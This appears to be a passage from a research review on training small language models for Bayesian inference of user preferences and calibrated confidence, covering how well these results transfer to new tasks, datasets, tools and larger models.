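The Bayes-trained models did best throughout, except that training directly on the products worked better. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the Bayes-trained models still improved over the rounds. In that test they beat the exact Bayesian Assistant, whose model did not account for people choosing against their stated preferences. Untrained models also did well with people from the start, probably because most people prefer cheaper flights, but these models did not learn about the individual user.

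The flight, hotel and product tasks all require the model to infer fixed preferences from choices. When Li, Chang and Garcia trained a model on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, it did not improve on the untrained model by more than chance variation, and one combination made it worse. The evidence therefore supports transfer between problems with the same structure, but not a general skill of Bayesian updating. A developer could not assume that a model trained on flight choices would weigh an error log correctly.

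Confidence training carried over only partly to new questions. On six other datasets, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA-trained model had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness. Its AUROC of 0.68 was almost as high as on HotpotQA, so it still ranked its answers about as well, but its confidence levels did not match its accuracy. Recalibrating it on a few labelled examples from the new task might correct much of this mismatch. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

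Hathidara's TextWorld result came from retraining the agent in TextWorld, so it supports using the method in a new environment but doesn't show that an already trained agent can be reused there. None of these experiments replaced an agent's tools after training. Searching made an untrained small model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them, so confidence learned with one tool may be too high or too low with another.

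These experiments trained small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hathidara also trained a 14-billion-parameter version, and its pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 in a limited test. Qiu and colleagues did not train larger models or models that reason in writing. Larger models may have less to gain from this training. Without special training, Llama 3 70B reached 58% on the flight task after five rounds, compared with 38% for the 8B version, though the Bayes-trained 8B model reached 75%.
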